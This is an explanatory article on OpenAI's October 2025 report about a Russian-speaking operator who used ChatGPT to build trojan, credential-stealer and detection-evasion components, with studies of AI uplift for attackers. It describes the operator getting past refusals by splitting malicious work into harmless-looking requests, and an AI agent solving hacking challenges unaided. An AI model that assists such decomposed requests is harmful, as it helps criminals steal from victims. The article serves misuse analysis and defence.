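# Russian-speaking criminals' use of ChatGPT to build a remote-access trojan (OpenAI report, October 2025)

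## The October 2025 report and the kind of malware involved

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a small number of ChatGPT accounts apparently tied to Russian-speaking criminal groups. The users had been trying to get the model to write parts of a remote-access trojan, programs that steal saved passwords, and features for avoiding detection. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the model refused openly malicious requests, so they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had given them anything they could not have got from public sources. This finding concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the best alternative, such as a web search.

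Nearly everything known about the case comes from four pages written by OpenAI, whose product the criminals misused. OpenAI saw the conversations, but it inferred who was behind them and what became of the code, and no outside investigator has published a check of either inference. OpenAI's web page on the case, *Cyber Operation* (2025), is almost identical to those four pages, so it provides no independent confirmation.

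### What this kind of malware does

A remote-access trojan, or RAT, is malware that lets an attacker watch and control a victim's computer from afar. Much like a helpdesk technician in a remote support session, the attacker can see the screen, access files, and use the mouse and keyboard, but without the victim's knowledge or consent. Such programs are called trojans because they arrive disguised as something the victim wants.

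A credential stealer has the narrower purpose of collecting saved passwords, login cookies and often cryptocurrency wallet data, and it may finish within minutes. A website stores a login cookie in the browser so that the user doesn't have to sign in at every visit. These cookies matter as much as passwords because a thief who copies a valid one can often get into the account without the password or the code sent to the owner's phone.

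OpenAI's own staff have been targeted with a remote-access trojan. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes how SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, emailed employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support. Opening the attachment would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages while launching SugarGh0st in the background, a trojan that could run the group's commands, take screenshots and send out data. The company's security systems blocked the emails before they reached any corporate inbox.

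A bookkeeper might download and run what she thinks is a free copy of an expensive PDF editor. The program is actually a loader, a small program that brings other malware onto a machine and runs it. Attackers like to keep the loader separate from the malware it delivers because a small, simple program attracts less notice and because they can change the malware later.

Her antivirus software should recognise the malicious program, since security companies keep catalogues of known ones. The attacker has therefore put it through a crypter, a tool that disguises malware so that security software does not recognise it. Each disguise works only until security companies learn to detect it, so the attacker keeps needing new ones.

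The loader first starts a credential stealer, which gathers the bookkeeper's passwords and cookies, including the logins for her firm's bank and payroll. The next step is exfiltration, which means sending the stolen data out of the victim's machine. Attackers often route the data through an everyday service so that the traffic looks ordinary. The user in OpenAI's case wanted help sending files through the messaging app Telegram.

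The loader then installs a RAT, which stays on the computer and from time to time contacts the attacker's command and control (C2), the servers and channels through which an attacker directs infected machines. This lets the attacker come back weeks later, when the bookkeeper has opened something more valuable than her email.

Meanwhile, the thief sells the bookkeeper's logins. He may have no use for a small firm's payroll system, so he bundles them with those of a few thousand other victims. A buyer picks out the payroll account and diverts a month's wages, or resells the access to a gang that extorts companies. The bookkeeper may learn of the infection only when money goes missing.

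Criminals were using these techniques long before chatbots existed. OpenAI wrote that the ability of ScopeCreep, another piece of malware whose developer used ChatGPT, to gain higher privileges, stay on the machine, harvest credentials and give remote access was "not particularly novel". The components in the October 2025 case were not particularly novel either, but a language model might change how much work it takes to build and maintain them.

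### OpenAI's threat reports

The case belongs to a series of OpenAI reports that began on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Working with Microsoft, the company had closed the accounts of five government-linked hacking groups: two Chinese, one Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian. The groups had mostly used its models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and do basic programming. In May 2024, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five propaganda campaigns whose operators hid their identities.

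By October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks in total. The figure includes hackers, scammers and propagandists, and covers only the networks that the company both caught and chose to report, so it doesn't show how common misuse is.

The cyber cases follow a fixed format, which OpenAI explained in its October 2024 report. OpenAI adapted it from a scheme that Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, had for describing influence campaigns by actor, behavior and content. OpenAI replaced "content" with "completions", the term for the text a model returns, and added "impact" at the end. "Actor" covers who OpenAI thinks was behind the accounts and why. "Behavior" covers how the actors operated, "completions" what they got the model to produce, and "impact" how OpenAI responded and what difference it believes the model made. Cyber cases usually also include a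 table that sorts the requests into categories Microsoft proposed adding to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

The format of OpenAI's threat reports grew up around propaganda and fits malware rather badly. Propaganda has to appear in public to work, so investigators can find it and count its audience. The October 2025 report states that one Russian campaign's main account on X had 172 followers and that its most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views. Malware operates out of sight, and OpenAI may see it being developed but seldom sees it used. The company observed in 2024 that most of the misuse it sees falls in a middle phase, after people have acquired email addresses and other basic tools and before they release a finished product.

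Under "impact", OpenAI's malware cases tend to list bans and a judgement about whether its models gave the attackers new capabilities, rather than victims and losses. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that its models did not appear to have given SweetSpecter capabilities it "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources", and a year later it used the same words about the Russian-speaking criminals. The statement may be true each time, but it does not show how thoroughly anyone checked. The evidence is thin even for scams, where the criminals discuss their takings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) estimates that one romance scam had hundreds of targets, but acknowledges that this estimate is based on the scammers' own messages.

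The series has since moved towards other subjects, and none of the four later reports described here has a malware case. That February 2026 report deals mainly with scams and influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, covers two campaigns of Chinese origin, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian one. The format has also loosened, and in August 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) replaced "behavior" and "completions" with "AI activity" and "non-AI activity".

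### The report of 7 October 2025

The October 2025 report is 37 pages long and covers the previous quarter. Its seven named authors include Ben Nimmo, Kimo Bumanglag and Michael Flossman. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) summed up the findings in the short notice announcing the report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, writing that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

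Three of the cases concern hacking, and the Russian-language one comes first. The second covers a cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Korean and worked on malware and command and control. OpenAI's findings overlapped with research by the security company Trellix into phishing attacks (deceptive emails that trick people into giving up access) on South Korean diplomatic missions, in which the attackers deployed a RAT called XenoRAT. The users' language, working hours and themes fitted what security researchers believe about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity to them. Each account seemed to stick to one job, such as converting browser extensions or setting up a private network. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious programs in Trellix's research.

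In the third case the users wrote in Chinese. Their activity overlapped with that of threat groups already described by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They used ChatGPT to draft phishing emails in several languages and debug their tools. The email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI thought the users competent but unsophisticated. They discussed in detail how to encrypt their traffic but protected it with a single fixed key.

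Readers can compare OpenAI's findings on the Korean and Chinese cases with other companies' independent research, but no such research is available for the Russian-language case. OpenAI linked the Russian-language accounts to criminal groups because it saw them posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. It cited no outside research on the malware or on anyone it may have infected.

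The rest of the report covers scam networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and two covert influence operations, one from Russia and one probably from China. It also covers users, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, who wanted help with surveillance proposals and profiling.

Across these cases, OpenAI saw people increasingly using several AI models at once, a trend that bears directly on the malware. The Chinese-speaking hackers asked ChatGPT about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. An influence operation that OpenAI had disrupted under the name "A2Z" shared an actor with one that its competitor Anthropic exposed the following year. When an AI company bans someone, it can no longer see what they do, and they may continue with another model. Even before the ban, it may have seen only part of their work.

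### The gray zone

Much of what OpenAI's investigators look at is not obviously criminal. The company uses "gray zone" for requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on who makes them and why. Its examples are translating a text, modifying code and creating a website.

Building malware involves many such requests. One example is code that reads the passwords stored in a browser. A developer needs it to let people move their logins to another browser, a forensic examiner needs it to search a seized laptop, and a thief needs it to steal the passwords. All three might phrase the request the same way and get much the same code. A model that has only the request to go on must either help all three or refuse all three, which would make it useless to many programmers.

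This is why OpenAI says it looks at patterns of behaviour over time and does not judge prompts in isolation. It wants to catch threat actors without disrupting other users' work. In the Russian-language case, the overall pattern was much stronger evidence than a request for any one piece would have been. One operator used several accounts to ask for pieces that together covered loading, disguise, theft and exfiltration, and evidence of the work appeared in a criminal Telegram channel.

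Sometimes the revealing part of the pattern is outside the conversations. The SweetSpecter investigation in 2024 began with a tip that the group was sending malicious emails to OpenAI's employees. OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it. One question from those accounts, about which content management systems are popular abroad, was something any web designer might ask and looked suspicious only because of the link to the emails.

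A pattern of misuse takes time to emerge, and the model keeps answering in the meantime. Refusals work immediately but stop only requests that are plainly malicious, while bans catch the rest after the user has already received some of the code. By OpenAI's own description, the Russian-speaking operator did obtain working code. Banning users based on patterns of requests must also produce some mistakes, since penetration testers and security researchers, who break into systems with permission, ask for many of the same things in much the same order. OpenAI gives no figure in the report for how many of them it has banned in error.

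## What OpenAI found in the accounts and what it did

### Who was behind the accounts

OpenAI concluded only that the accounts "appear to be affiliated" with Russian-speaking criminal groups, based on posts in the criminal Telegram channel. It did not name the channel or describe the posts, which could have been screenshots of half-finished code, samples of stolen data or an advertisement for a finished product. Each would suggest a different stage of the work.

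Posting in a criminal channel is good evidence of criminal intent, since someone testing their own employer's defences has little reason to show off there. It is weaker evidence that the person belongs to a criminal group, because a freelancer looking for buyers or a newcomer seeking attention might also post there. OpenAI's wording does not settle the question. It refers to criminal "groups" but connects the activity to a single "Russian-language operator managing multiple accounts", who could be a member of one gang or a developer who supplies several.

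OpenAI also assessed that a single person ran the accounts, but it did not publish its reasons. One likely reason is that the same code appeared repeatedly in different conversations, although two partners sharing a project could produce the same pattern.

The operator connected through proxies (relays that hide a user's real internet address) and used "ephemeral hosting" (servers rented briefly and then abandoned). Both make a person hard to locate. An address in Amsterdam, for example, might be only the relay's.

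OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal circles but did not identify a nationality or a state. Millions of people in Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and elsewhere speak Russian. In the same report, OpenAI wrote that a propaganda campaign called "Stop News" had "originated in Russia", so it was willing to name a country when it thought the evidence was good enough. In June 2025 it was more explicit about what it did not know, writing that it could not determine the "locations or nationalities" of a group of apparently fraudulent job applicants.

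Some news reports blurred the distinction between criminals and state hackers. *OpenAI Blocks Global Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks* (Underhill, 2025) describes hacking efforts "originating from Russia, North Korea, and China" and puts this one under the heading "Nation-state hackers tap AI tools". Witts (2025), in *OpenAI*, refers to "State-Linked Groups" in the headline and uses the malware developer as the first example. *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (Axios, 2025) correctly describes "Russian-speaking criminal groups", but in a passage about foreign adversaries experimenting with ChatGPT. Readers who think the operator is a Russian intelligence officer will expect espionage, but code for emptying cryptocurrency wallets suggests a financial motive.

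### How the operator worked

OpenAI wrote that the model refused direct requests for malicious content, so the operator typically asked for harmless-looking pieces of code ("building-block code") and likely assembled them elsewhere.

The word "so" implies that the refusals caused the change of approach. That is plausible, but programmers break large projects into small pieces anyway, and chatbots tend to handle small pieces better. If the refusals forced the operator to work this way, the safeguards added some time and effort, but they added very little if the operator would have done so regardless. A timeline of the requests would help settle this, but OpenAI did not publish one.

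The requests varied greatly in difficulty. OpenAI wrote that many "required deep Windows-platform knowledge" and repeated debugging, but did not make clear whether the operator had that knowledge or relied on the model for it. The case study's subtitle describes the developer as "vibe-coding", a term for telling an AI model in ordinary language what a program should do and accepting the code with little scrutiny. That suggests reliance on the model, but OpenAI's description of patient work on the inner parts of Windows suggests the operator already had the knowledge. The conversations could have come from a skilled programmer saving time or a weaker one relying on the model.

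The accounts also contained requests for routine tasks, including generating passwords in bulk and automating job applications. OpenAI did not explain what these were for. Bulk passwords are useful for registering many accounts. The job applications may have been part of a fraud or a real job search.

The operator also returned to the same code across many conversations, using only a few accounts. OpenAI took this as a sign of "ongoing development rather than occasional testing", which seems right, since people who are merely curious whether ChatGPT will write malware tend to ask a few times and leave. The debugging also suggests that the operator was running at least some of the code, because programmers find most of their errors that way.

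Working this way left a record of their activity. The developer in OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) was more careful, using each account for one conversation about one improvement before abandoning it.

### What the code was for

The operator obtained what OpenAI calls "working code and deployment guidance" for many components. OpenAI lists them in technical shorthand, but most correspond to stages in the bookkeeper's infection. The table sorts the components by purpose and gives OpenAI's category for each. "LLM" stands for large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT.

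| Purpose | What the code was meant to do | OpenAI's category |
|---|---|---|
| Running code unseen | Start a program in the computer's memory, where security software may not notice it | LLM-Optimized Payload Crafting |
| Disguise | Change a program's appearance so that security software does not recognise it | LLM-Enhanced Anomaly Detection Evasion |
| Theft | Collect browser logins, cookies and wallet data, watch or replace the clipboard, and send the results out | LLM-Assisted Post-Compromise Activity |
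| Remote control | Stream video from the victim's machine and imitate its mouse and keyboard | LLM Guided Infrastructure Profiling |
| Hidden infrastructure | Relay traffic between the attacker and infected machines | LLM Guided Infrastructure Profiling |
| Getting past Windows warnings | Run a program without the alerts that Windows would normally show | None |

Replacing the clipboard's contents is a way of stealing cryptocurrency. A wallet address is a long string of letters and digits, so people usually copy and paste it. Malware can swap the copied address for the thief's, and the victim then sends the payment to the thief. Cryptocurrency payments usually can't be reversed.

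Some components may have been incomplete. For one of the browser protections, OpenAI mentions only "scaffolds", meaning frameworks that still need filling in.

The categories come from what OpenAI calls the "LLM ATT&CK Framework", which goes back to Microsoft's proposals for MITRE ATT&CK. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) listed nine ways attackers might use language models, so that companies could describe misuse in the same terms. The nine included detection evasion and payload crafting, which means preparing the malicious code that an attack delivers.

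The other two labels in this case are not on Microsoft's list. OpenAI had already used the post-compromise category a year earlier, in *CyberAv3ngers* (2024), for an Iran-linked group's questions about extracting passwords. "Infrastructure profiling" is an odd name for what the operator was doing, since profiling suggests studying someone else's network and the operator was building their own. The scheme is best treated as a working vocabulary that OpenAI adjusts over time. The categories describe what a request was for, not whether the code worked or how much harm it could do.

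Anthropic has since introduced a scheme with a very similar name, the "LLM ATT&CK Navigator", in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It sorts the activity of accounts banned by Anthropic under MITRE's own numbered techniques and gives each account a risk score. The two schemes use different categories, so their counts cannot be compared directly.

The empty cell in the last row of the table is odd, because Microsoft's list includes a category for bypassing security features. The omission may mean nothing, since OpenAI calls its table a set of "representative examples". But anyone who reads only that table will miss some of the outputs that are hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the refusals.

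### The refusals and the "working code"

OpenAI wrote that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests". In this case, they refused direct requests for exploits, which take advantage of flaws in software, and for keyloggers, which record what a person types. But the operator still got working code for bypassing Windows' warnings and replacing the contents of the clipboard.

Both statements can be true because OpenAI says the requests its models refused were "clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application". Under that test, a request with even one lawful use is allowed, and nearly everything in the table has a lawful use in security testing.

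OpenAI also stated that the outputs "are not inherently malicious" unless someone misuses them outside ChatGPT. It wrote this directly after describing the code for disguising programs, monitoring the clipboard and sending files out. The Windows bypasses and the clipboard replacement appear later in the case study, where OpenAI does not repeat the reassurance, so it is unclear whether OpenAI meant it to cover them. In the summary at the front of the report, OpenAI makes a broader claim, that the hackers' requests were "generally" innocuous on their face.

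OpenAI is right that the simpler pieces of code have legitimate uses. Game studios scramble their programs to make cheating harder, clipboard managers keep a history of what the user has copied, and many hobbyists have written Telegram bots that send files. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, one of the more careful news accounts, notes that cybersecurity defenders could use the disguising and exfiltration code just as easily.

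The bypasses could also have had a legitimate purpose. Companies pay penetration testers to find out whether an attacker could get past these warnings, and the testers need code that does it. OpenAI's investigators wrote their list after seeing the whole pattern, so a label like "clipboard-hijack" records what they concluded the code was for. The request itself may have sounded far more ordinary.

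The case against OpenAI starts with what the code does. Windows displays warnings so that people stop and think before they run an unfamiliar program or give it control of the computer, and a bypass removes that pause. Legitimate software companies can instead sign their programs with a certificate that identifies them. Clipboard replacement is even harder to excuse when the same tooling sends data out, because an innocent text-replacement tool doesn't need to send data to anyone.

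The models refused requests for keyloggers, which makes the line between what they allowed and what they refused look stranger. Some parents and employers use keyloggers lawfully. If having a legitimate use was enough for the bypasses, it is not obvious why it was not enough for keyloggers. Perhaps the operator asked for the keylogger in openly criminal terms and for the bypasses in neutral ones. If so, the models were responding more to the phrasing than to the danger of the code, which would be a weak safeguard against anyone willing to rephrase.

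OpenAI's reassurance is unconvincing for the bypasses and the clipboard replacement, if it was meant to cover everything the operator received. Penetration testers need such code, but that is a reason to give it to people who have shown they do this work, and nothing in the case study suggests the operator had. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic now sends riskier requests of this kind through a verification programme for security professionals, so it doesn't have to either help everyone or refuse everyone.

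Outsiders can do little more to check whether the models "consistently" refused clearly malicious requests, because OpenAI has published none of the prompts and no figures for how many requests the models refused or answered. If investigators count a request as clearly malicious partly because a model refused it, the reasoning is circular, and the models will seem to have refused every clearly malicious request. An outside reviewer could avoid this by judging a sample of the prompts without knowing how the models had responded.

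### The bans and the gaps in the record

OpenAI disabled all the accounts it associated with the activity. It also shared indicators with industry partners. Indicators are technical traces, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that help others recognise the same actor. OpenAI's safety teams use what they learn from such cases to improve detection and adjust how the models behave.

The case study does not name the partners or include the indicators. A security company that received the indicators may be able to spot the operator's servers or files, but a small firm like the bookkeeper's has nothing to search for. The operator kept whatever code they had already copied and, having run several accounts through proxies, could probably open another without much difficulty.

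OpenAI has not disclosed how it found the accounts, or how many there were beyond "a small number". It has not said when the operator was active or which versions of its models the operator used. The malware has no public name, and OpenAI released no samples of it. The case study mentions no victims or arrests.

OpenAI dated its web page on the case 1 October 2025, six days before the report came out. The date probably marks only the month, since OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) and the ScopeCreep page are also dated the first of the month. It does not show when OpenAI banned the accounts.

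OpenAI has not reported whether the operator came back, though it sometimes mentions such attempts. In June 2025 it wrote that the people behind a propaganda campaign linked to a Philippine marketing company had apparently tried several times to return after their first accounts were banned. The lack of such a report here is only weak evidence that the operator gave up, because OpenAI might not recognise someone who returned with new accounts, proxies and habits.

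Some of this secrecy is sensible. If OpenAI explained how it linked the accounts, the operator would learn what to change next time. But outsiders would learn a good deal from a count of refused requests and the names of the models involved, and it is harder to see how either would help the operator.

### What account logs cannot show

OpenAI's logs contain what the operator typed and what ChatGPT replied, but not what the operator did with the code after copying it. The operator might have built it into a working trojan, rewritten it with another model, sold it or given up on it, and the logs could look much the same in each case. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what happened off its platform. It adds that nobody used its models to run the malware, so if the operator ran a finished program, it was somewhere OpenAI could not see.

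For the code to hurt anyone, the operator or a customer had to assemble the pieces, get the result onto someone's computer and collect the stolen data. These steps leave evidence outside ChatGPT, such as on an infected laptop, in a security company's malware collection or on a market for stolen logins. An investigator would have to match that evidence to the conversations, perhaps through a server address or a distinctive stretch of code. A crypter makes matching harder because it changes what the finished program looks like.

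OpenAI had outside evidence in the ScopeCreep case. The developer was distributing the malware through a public code repository, and some samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. For the October 2025 case, the only outside evidence OpenAI mentions is the Telegram posts. They might show a finished program or even stolen data, but readers can't tell because OpenAI doesn't describe them.

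Several journalists nevertheless wrote as if the trojan existed. The Hacker News (2025) left out OpenAI's "likely" and reported that the operator's code "was then assembled". Underhill went further and wrote that the pieces became "functional malware". IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* says that the operator had a complete "malware tool" and that OpenAI disrupted its use, when OpenAI actually disrupted the operator's access to ChatGPT. The Hacker News also dropped a negative from OpenAI's judgement about new capabilities, and so reported that OpenAI had confirmed that ChatGPT provided them. This was presumably a slip, because the rest of that sentence is about small gains in efficiency.

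OpenAI had a limited view of the operator's activity even while the accounts were open. According to Axios, Ben Nimmo told journalists that because attackers use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of what they do with any one of them. When ChatGPT refused a request, the operator may have taken it to a model that accepted it. OpenAI presents no evidence of this, but its logs would be unlikely to contain any.

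The case is worth taking seriously even though it has no known victims. Guru and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which someone with clear criminal intent uses a model to build working malware and investigators have no sign that anyone has deployed it. A conventional risk formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so an impact of zero makes the whole score zero. Anthropic's formula adds its components instead, because the company wants to catch such people before they have victims. The score measures how worrying the misuse is, and Guru and colleagues caution that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

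## How much the model helped: OpenAI's judgement and the experiments

### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the operator "novel capabilities or directions" beyond what public sources offered. "Directions" presumably means ideas about what to try next. The finding doesn't cover time or effort, so it would be true even if ChatGPT had saved the operator months of work.

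Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters on a press call that OpenAI had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities". According to WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, he was speaking about every case the company had disrupted, not this one specifically. The OpenAI report uses the phrase "incremental efficiency" to describe the Chinese-speaking hackers, but not in the Russian-language case. Flossman also went slightly further than the written judgement, which was only that OpenAI had seen no evidence of new capabilities.

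On the same call Ben Nimmo repeated a verdict from the year before, "evolution, not revolution", and added that in AI "evolution moves fast".

### New capability and efficiency gain

A model gives someone a new capability if it lets them do what they could not otherwise have done. It gives them an efficiency gain if they could already do the work but now do it faster, cheaper or more often. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express both with one ratio:

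U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A value of 1 means the AI made no difference, and 5 means people did five times as well. If someone could not do the task at all without AI, the bottom of the fraction is zero, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite and call it a "novel-capability flag". *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), similarly distinguishes "capability uplift", meaning better skills that let more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", meaning attacks on a larger scale or at greater speed.

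Suppose a malware developer needs 20 hours to build a component from public sources and 10 hours with a chatbot. In a 40-hour week he finishes four components instead of two, so U is 2. He still can't build anything he couldn't build before, so OpenAI's judgement would be true of him. But if each component is a new disguise that gets his malware past antivirus software for one day, the malware now gets through on four days a week instead of two.

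The effect grows if the easier work also attracts more criminals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attempts per attacker multiplied by the number of attackers with AI available, divided by the same product without AI. If each attacker makes twice as many attempts and there are one and a half times as many attackers, the volume uplift is 3, and defenders would face three times as many attacks even if no attacker had learned a new technique.

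Faster coding does not always mean more victims, though. Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that attackers find hardest. If the invented developer struggles mainly to get people to download his fake PDF editor, faster coding will give him extra components but no more infections. OpenAI has not said what was holding back the operator in its report.

The two kinds of uplift are also harder to tell apart when AI saves a lot of time. Cutting a job from 2,000 hours to 20 is formally an efficiency gain, but few criminals would have spent a year on it without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is this kind of sharp drop in the time and effort needed for slow or highly skilled work. The kind of uplift also depends on the user's skill. Code that saves an expert an evening might be something a beginner would never have got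 working alone, so it matters that OpenAI left the operator's own skill unclear.

Google DeepMind's findings from early 2025 mostly support Flossman. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They also tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI was mainly adding speed and scale. But they also saw significant potential for AI to help with stages of an attack that researchers had neglected, including evading detection and keeping access to a compromised machine. Much of the help the operator wanted was with evading detection.

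### Why "no evidence" is a weak finding

Measuring uplift requires a comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. OpenAI's logs cover only the third, so nobody knows what this operator would have built in the same period without ChatGPT.

OpenAI's finding is still decent evidence that the model did not invent new attack methods, because experienced investigators reading the logs would probably have noticed a technique that security researchers had never described.

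It is much weaker evidence about how much the model helped the operator personally. Suppose ChatGPT fixed a problem that would have made a mediocre programmer give up. An investigator looking for novelty in the log would find only an ordinary debugging session about a well-known technique, but the programmer would have gained a capability he did not have before.

A controlled experiment can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how large an effect would be too small to worry about, then check whether their data rule out anything larger. They also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a fivefold improvement as an example of such an effect. That threshold may suit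 catastrophic weapons better than everyday malware, where even a doubling like the invented developer's could hurt many people.

### Were the techniques already public?

OpenAI did not list the public resources it meant, but the dates of public documentation provide a rough check. MITRE ATT&CK has had entries on stealing clipboard data and on hiding code in another program's memory since 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI's claim is easy to accept for the clipboard tools and the programs that run in memory.

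It is harder to judge how much the model helped with stealing browser cookies, because the defences changed more recently. In July 2024 Google added a protection to Chrome on Windows that makes it harder for other programs to decrypt the browser's cookies. By September the sellers of several credential stealers were advertising versions that got around it, and in October a security researcher published a tool that did the same. The knowledge was therefore public about a year before OpenAI's report, but it was newer and less widely documented than the knowledge needed for the other components. This is also the one component for which OpenAI mentions only "scaffolds".

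But a publicly known technique still has to be turned into working code. A catalogue entry describes for defenders what attackers do, and a published tool may not fit into someone else's half-finished program. No public web page could have explained what was wrong with the operator's own code. A knowledgeable friend or a criminal forum might have, more slowly and perhaps for money. OpenAI's claim is convincing about the ideas behind the malware but barely addresses the work of implementing them.

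### Two experiments with novices

Two experiments have measured what OpenAI could not, using models from about the time of its report.

The larger experiment is a randomised controlled trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants hacking challenges on practice systems. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Only half of the participants had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

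The main test was whether people could complete any of three attack chains, each a full attack from start to finish. The differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with technical backgrounds. Aguirre and colleagues say there is limited evidence that novices gained more.

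AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their performance throughout.

AI may also have saved time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. The figures are also less reliable because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slower participants finish, their times would have lowered the AI group's average speed and hidden part of the benefit.

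Refusals hindered participants but didn't necessarily stop them. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, covers only novices. A "script kiddie" is a low-skill attacker who relies on tools written by others. In 101 attempts at eight multi-step tasks, 38 novices worked either with code written by a language model or with the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average. The 95% confidence interval was 0.16 to 1.71, so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two steps. Che and colleagues also found that models seldom refused a harmful task when it was split into harmless-looking steps.

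A second analysis, which compared results task by task, estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would outperform one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not significant. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few to tell whether the code helped. They also found that weaker participants benefited most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those in roughly the bottom 60% closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers.

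The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to, because RAND mainly counted completed attacks. Getting one step further is useful, but it doesn't complete an attack. Both teams saw signs that AI helps beginners get started. Neither result shows that AI made no difference, and an 18-point gain would be substantial if it proved real.

### From novices to a skilled developer

The operator in OpenAI's report was probably not a novice, since many of the requests called for Windows expertise. RAND's participants had eight hours to break into prepared systems, whereas the operator was writing malware over many conversations, which is closer to ordinary software development. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on stand-in tasks like RAND's does not always predict performance on real ones.

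If AI mainly helps less skilled people catch up, a skilled developer should gain less than the novices did. RAND's technical participants fit that pattern, with a gain of 5 points and a 1.4-fold speed-up, though the numbers are uncertain.

Competition results suggest the opposite about speed. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* reports that elite teams using AI worked three to four times faster on each challenge. According to IT Brief New Zealand, weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, so it has a commercial interest in showing that skilled people get more out of AI. The pattern is still plausible, because an expert can quickly tell when a model's answer is wrong.

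For a skilled operator, the best guess therefore seems to be an efficiency gain, possibly a large one. If the operator was less skilled than OpenAI's description suggests, the model is more likely to have given them a new capability, and the experiments with novices are a better guide.

### Newer models and OpenAI's later statements

RAND's trial went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool in which a model runs commands and corrects its own mistakes instead of only advising a person. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts containing no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only when programs froze.

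People with a chatbot and eight hours had almost never succeeded at the harder chains, but a beginner able to install Claude Code now could. This is close to what Vaccaro and colleagues mean by a novel capability.

The comparison calls for caution because, in at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. The targets also had no defenders watching for intruders and responding. Sperisen and colleagues note that such tests leave out any help that AI gives to defenders, and they want future tests to include active opposition.

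In OpenAI's own tests, its models improved quickly at hacking puzzles around the time of the October 2025 report. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) gives success rates on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the internal system it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can either develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions.

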